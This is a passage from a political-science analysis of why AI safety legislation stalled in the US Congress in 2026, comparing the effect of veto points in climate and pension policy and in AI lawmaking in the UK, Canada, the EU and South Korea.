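Senators tried to agree on a text before introducing a bill. Republicans held 53 seats, so a bill needed at least seven Democrats to end debate, and Cruz negotiated with Klobuchar. Thune, now the majority leader, also took part. Cruz's committee could have approved a purely Republican bill, but it would have had little hope of passing on the floor. The 60-vote rule often affects bills in this way even when no senator filibusters.

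The talks attracted more attention in early September, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. He said that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity by 2030. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had made her concerns public.

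The senators' main idea was a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. The Commerce Secretary would be able to demand proof and send government auditors to test a company's products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senators also discussed giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model, and stopping states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Reuters' sources, an unnamed aide and lobbyists, could not say what would count as "reasonable".

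Settling the differences between the Senate plans and the House bill would have taken time. The Senate plans relied on government auditors rather than the private verifiers in the House bill. They also used a standard of reasonable care, which is familiar from accident law and had appeared in SB 1047, whereas the House bill weighed a model's risks against its benefits.

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz wanted to go ahead but said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

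It is unclear which disagreement mattered most. Cantwell's objections suggest that Democrats disagreed among themselves as well as with Republicans, and industry may have influenced the talks in private. Voter indifference is a weaker explanation, because senators in both parties evidently thought the subject worth their time just before an election. Thune said publicly that Congress could limit the more serious threats without losing the race with other countries.

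### Trump's position and the White House accord

Even if senators had agreed on a bill, it might not have become law. On 14 September, Trump said the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took to mean that he might refuse to sign new rules. His opposition also made compromise less attractive, since senators would have had to defend a difficult vote on a bill he might veto anyway.

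On 29 September, Trump signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary promise to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. The accord probably did not cause the standstill, which was reported the same day, but it gave opponents of a law a reason to say that none was needed.

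Voluntary promises do not always prevent laws. The chemical industry's trade group came to support federal rules partly because competitors had ignored its voluntary code. The six signatories could also come to support a law if rivals who did not sign spend less on safety. Or they could see the accord as a cheaper alternative to a law. Their lobbying in 2027 will show which.

### The lame-duck session

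Congress can pass a major bill in a lame-duck session. The Senate advanced a bill on federal permits on 9 November and passed it by 62 votes to 33 later that month, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December. The bill is nearly 500 pages long and will speed up approval of data centres on federal land, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026).

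HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reports that two Oregon Democrats, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, refused to agree to a limit on debate time. Their refusal kept senators from considering a set of amendments but did not stop the permitting bill. The House accepted the Senate's text unchanged. Members of both parties had written the bill, and the President said he would sign it. The AI safety bill had neither an agreed text nor the President's support.

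Some Democrats wanted to delay the permits bill until January, when their party would control both chambers. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, argued that they could get a much better bill then. Forty-six House Democrats voted for the permits bill anyway. Supporters of AI safety rules have the same reason to wait, and that may be why Trahan rewrote her preemption clause after the election.

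Congress came much closer to passing restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December, leaders in both chambers had approved adding three bills to the defence bill. One would block, for at least 18 months, sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line. Another would require exported chips to be trackable, and the third would limit sales of chipmaking machines. The defence bill's final text had not yet appeared.

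A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure. The main change was a scandal in November 2026 over Nvidia's chief executive and the company's sales to China, which made the company's lobbying much less effective. The bills were ready by then, and they could be attached to a must-pass bill. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval.

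The chip bills show that Congress can impose large costs on one of the richest companies in the world. But members could present these bills as measures against China, whereas concern about China is usually an argument against safety duties on American developers. The chip bills also raise no dispute about state laws, because export controls are a federal matter.

### The new Congress

The FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If its sponsors reintroduce it, committee chairs should be less of an obstacle, because Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren, both on the House Democrats' AI commission, are in line to lead the two committees that received it.

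Democrats disagree about whether those committees should keep responsibility for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, said in October that he had not ruled out a select committee on AI, which would bring together work now split among several committees. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against the idea to protect their committees' authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said what he thinks of a joint committee.

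A select committee would help a bill most if it could approve legislation, but the House often withholds that power. Its select committee on the climate crisis, which began work in 2019, could hold hearings and make recommendations but had to leave bills to the regular committees. A similar committee would threaten the chairs less, but the FRONTIER Act would still have to go through the same two committees. Chairs who resist a select committee may support a law, since they may want to write it themselves.

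A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus avoids the dispute because it has no formal power. By the end of November it had more than two dozen House members, who plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after an AI system malfunctions.

The elections gave Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, with three House races missing from the count. Democrats can therefore control the agenda and pass a bill in the House, but they cannot enact one over Republican opposition.

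| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

These numbers hold only if every member votes and every Democrat votes in favor. Supporters might be able to win four Republican senators for a bill that Thune's party was recently negotiating. Eleven would be a quarter of all Republican senators, and they would have to vote openly against their President. In the House, the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors, so its supporters would need at least 28 more Republican votes.

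Trump's position therefore matters more than the filibuster, as in the gridlock model when the President opposes stricter rules. He might still sign a safety law in return for something he wants. His administration has asked Congress for a single national standard, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have provided one for catastrophic risks. The November version offers him much less. Democrats who follow Trahan may therefore find it easier to pass a bill in the House but harder to make it law.

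They could instead add the safety rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the next defence bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him. Cruz, or whichever Republican replaces him on the Commerce Committee, could still object to the addition, and so would have a say over preemption.

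## Whether countries with fewer veto points do better

If veto points are the main reason bills against rare disasters fail, countries with fewer veto points should pass more of them. Immergut's comparison of health insurance in Sweden and Switzerland fits that prediction, but health insurance has little to do with disasters. Climate and pension laws are more like disaster laws, because they also impose costs now for benefits that arrive much later. AI allows a more direct test, since several governments have considered laws on the same technology within a few years of each other.

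### Climate and pension laws

In 1993 the Clinton administration gave up on a carbon tax because it could not pass one without the support of Senator Robert Byrd, who represented a coal state and chaired the Appropriations Committee. In 2009 a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits failed in the Senate because it lacked 60 votes. Grist recounts both failures and quotes the political scientist Matto Mildenberger, who says opponents in the United States have unusually many chances to block a climate law.

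Roger Karapin, another political scientist in the article, also points to elections. Members of Congress answer to local voters in very different places, and giving every state two senators increases the influence of thinly populated states with coal and oil. Removing a veto point such as the filibuster would not fix either problem.

The statistical evidence partly supports the theory. Among 23 OECD countries (mostly rich democracies), those with more veto points adopted fewer climate policies between 1996 and 2010. But a country with more policies doesn't necessarily cut emissions more, since one strict carbon tax may do more than ten minor programmes. It is also hard to separate the effect of a country's constitution from the effects of other differences, such as how much coal it mines.

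The kind of policy seems to matter too. *Veto points, interest groups* examined European Union members from 1996 to 2020. When a country's politics became more fragmented, its government gave more support to clean technology but set weaker emissions standards. Governments with larger majorities did the opposite. Similarly, the US Congress finds it easier to spend money on a hazard than to impose duties on companies.

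However, *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* finds that high-income democracies with proportional representation tend to invest more in climate policy and impose higher short-term costs on consumers. Proportional representation usually produces coalition governments, in which each party can block a law, so this finding suggests that countries with more veto players tend to have stronger climate policy.

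One possible reason is that politicians in these countries have less to fear from a small loss of support. A party that loses three percentage points of the vote under proportional representation loses about 3% of the seats. With single-member districts, it could lose dozens of close seats and control of the government. Boston lists such electoral safety as one of the three most important factors in the political scientist Alan Jacobs's work. The other two are the expected long-term benefits and the capacity of institutions.

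Jacobs's *Governing for the Long Term* compares the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He argues that investing in the future faces three obstacles: politicians risk losing votes over it, its effects are hard to predict, and interest groups would rather push costs onto somebody else than pay now for a later benefit.

Veto points can help with the last of these. In 1983 Congress brought forward payroll tax increases, which helped build up a reserve for future pensions. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government, which had a large majority, mainly cut future retirees' state pensions. Each American party could block a reform that put the whole burden on its own supporters, so both had a reason to accept a tax rise. Thatcher did not need the opposition's agreement. Two reforms are thin evidence, though, and Social Security was close to running out of money, which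 made doing nothing unattractive to Congress.

The idea of veto players is probably safer to use for identifying who could block a policy than for predicting how much a country will do. *Comparative analysis and conclusions* (2015), the final chapter of a book on climate politics, found it useful for identifying these potential blockers.

### AI laws in four places

The United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and South Korea all considered AI laws between 2021 and 2026, and their legislatures work very differently.

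| Place | Whose agreement a law needs | Who controls the agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The House of Commons, while the Lords can usually only delay | The government | The government never introduced its promised bill |
| Canada | Both chambers, with a minority government needing votes from another party | Mainly the government | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| European Union | The European Parliament and a large majority of national governments | The Commission, which writes the proposals | AI Act in force since August 2024 |
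| South Korea | The single-chamber National Assembly, subject to a presidential veto | Committees and party leaders in the Assembly | Law passed in December 2024 |

### The United Kingdom

Few governments have been better placed to pass an AI safety law than the UK's Labour government elected in 2024. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. Labour won a majority of more than 170 in the Commons. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot stop them for good, and by convention it does not defeat a bill promised in the governing party's manifesto.

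In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the coming session, repeated the promise. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complains that a draft was due by the end of 2024, but 20 months after the speech there was no bill and no consultation.

The bill stalled because ministers kept postponing it, not because it was voted down, and the explanations changed. In March 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) linked the delay to President Trump's very different approach to regulation. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that ministers later that year dropped the plan for a narrow bill in favour of a wider one that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year. Copyright added a second dispute to the bill, as preemption had to American bills. Hersey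 (2026), in *UK 'working with the community' on AI regulation, says govt official*, reports that by January 2026 an official was saying that a single bill was probably unsuitable.

The King's Speech of May 2026 had no AI bill either. It instead offered companies controlled trials of new products, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). By then Labour was preoccupied with whether to replace its leader, and Andy Burnham later became Prime Minister. His government's 7 September update on AI still listed no bill on frontier models.

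Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that he argued Britain lacks the power supply and data centres to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that the copyright claim overstated the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer but the state does not forbid the training. Narayan's argument also barely applies to models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain, which are most of the models that matter.

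Supporters of regulation in Parliament could not force the government to act. The Lords repeatedly tried to add AI rules to a data bill, including a duty to disclose the use of copyrighted material, but ministers in the Commons rejected them (Centre Think Tank, *AI leadership requires legislation*, 2025). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to ban superintelligence, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get far without the government's backing.

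A system with many veto points also gives supporters more places to try to pass a law. Grist notes that American states can pass climate laws when Congress does not, and California, New York and Illinois have done the same with AI. Supporters in Britain depended almost entirely on persuading the government.

The government has since taken small steps. Narayan said in a statement to Parliament on 12 October that ministers were considering how a cyber security bill, already in the Lords, could cover near misses and loss of control of AI systems (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the plans put no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it learn from AI cyber incidents, but Telecompaper's *UK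 govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the details would come in later regulations.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety rules. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), points out that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. No law guarantees the institute access to a model before release. The committee also found that the government lacks adequate powers to restrict or halt a model's use.

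Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He thinks international principles should come before a British law, and his government has set no timetable for legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Seeking international agreement first is a respectable reason to wait, because Britain cannot control what American and Chinese companies do at home, but a country can still set conditions for selling a model in its own market, as the European Union has done.

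By contrast, the Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government "will pass" the cyber security bill, a promise an American president could seldom make. A British government with a majority can usually get the laws it wants, so the missing AI bill is mainly evidence about what ministers wanted. This is consistent with veto player theory, which holds that having few veto players makes change possible but does not guarantee it, but it shows that removing veto points would not be enough to get an AI bill passed.

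### Canada

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. Critics complained that it left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and that the minister responsible for promoting the AI industry would also have enforced the rules.

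Justin Trudeau's Liberals lacked a majority, so they needed another party's votes in the Commons and on its committees. The bill went to committee in April 2023 and was still there on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. Unfinished government bills lapse when Parliament is prorogued, much as bills do at the end of a US Congress. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, called that year for less emphasis on regulation.

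Because Canada had a minority government, veto points mattered more there than in Britain, but opponents never defeated the Canadian bill. It moved slowly, had real defects, and ended because the Prime Minister needed time for his party to choose a successor. When one government controls most of the agenda, its internal troubles can stop an unrelated bill. Britain's leadership trouble in 2026 may have had a similar effect, although ministers had already been delaying the British bill for well over a year.

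### The European Union

Judging by veto points, the European Union should have found it hardest to pass an AI law. Both the Parliament and the Council, where the national governments vote, had to approve it. The Council approves a law only if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population, vote for it. Four governments representing more than 35% of the population can block a law.

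The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act mostly regulated uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Parliament added duties for the developers of general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

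The three countries have about 47% of the Union's population, so with one more government they could have blocked the law. In December they accepted a compromise under which all developers of general-purpose models have to provide documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and all 27 governments supported it in May.

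Several features of the system helped. The Commission has little money but wide power to propose rules for the common market, so regulation is its main way of acting. A proposal does not automatically lapse after an election, although negotiators wanted to finish before the one in June 2024. Most governments and companies also wanted to avoid a growing set of national laws, which was the alternative to a European one. In 2021 European countries had few AI laws for a European law to override, whereas US states had already passed their own AI safety laws before Congress negotiated seriously over overriding them.

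Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

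The Union has also postponed some of its rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The change, known as the omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed some of the duties until August 2028. The Commission's powers over the most capable models still began on time, so the delay affected the rules least related to catastrophes.

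The AI Act took more than three years to pass, while the omnibus took about eight months. The same institutions had to agree both times, but without agreement on the omnibus, the duties would have started within days. A deadline can speed up a law that weakens protection just as it speeds up a budget.

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law on 26 December 2024, by 260 votes to 1. Twelve days earlier, it had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol over his brief declaration of martial law. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly, and the parties were deeply divided on other subjects, yet they had merged 19 separate AI bills into this one.

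South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for managing safety incidents. But the largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. Much of the law promotes the industry, for example by supporting data centres and start-ups. Its passage shows that a bitterly divided government can pass an AI law with light duties, but is weak evidence of whether such a government could pass a strict one.

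### What four cases can show

The results don't fit the simplest version of the veto-point explanation. The European Union passed the strictest law despite having the most veto players, while the two parliamentary systems, where a government can usually control the agenda, passed nothing.

Four cases cannot show that veto points help. The European Union also has a huge market that AI companies are reluctant to leave, while Britain and Canada have more reason to worry that a strict law would drive companies elsewhere. Both also have close ties to the United States, whose government opposed much AI regulation from January 2025. The cases also do not show that veto points are harmless in Congress, where the FRONTIER Act has to pass several that a British bill would not face. But if veto points were the main reason AI safety bills stall everywhere, Britain should have had an AI safety law by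 2025.

### Laws that are easier to repeal

Having fewer veto points makes laws easier to remove as well as to pass. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, the general view is that existing policy is easier to adjust when there are fewer veto players. This helps legislators correct mistakes, but it is dangerous when voters have merely forgotten why a law exists.

Australia put a price on carbon in July 2012. The opposition promised to abolish it, won the 2013 election and did so in July 2014. The US Congress produced a similar reversal through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster. In August 2022 the Senate used it to pass a large package of clean-energy tax credits, 51 to 50, with the Vice President breaking the tie. In July 2025 a Republican Senate used the same procedure to end many of those credits early, again by 51 to 50. By contrast, the liability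 and double-hull rules of the Oil Pollution Act, which passed through the ordinary process, have lasted since 1990.

Suppose that in each four-year term, one country has a 40% chance of passing a safety law if it has none, and a 40% chance of repealing the law if it has one. Another country, with more veto points, has a 10% chance of each. In the very long run, both countries will have the law half the time, but the first country will approach that average faster.

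| Terms after the hazard appears | Chance the law is in force, few veto points | Chance the law is in force, many veto points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 48% | 18% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% |

With these numbers, fewer veto points give better protection against a new hazard, especially in the first few terms. The advantage disappears if having fewer veto points makes repeal easier by more than it makes passage easier. If the first country had a 70% chance of repealing the law each term, it would have the law only about 36% of the time in the long run. For a rare hazard, repeal could well be easier than passage, since companies notice the law's costs far more than voters notice its benefits.
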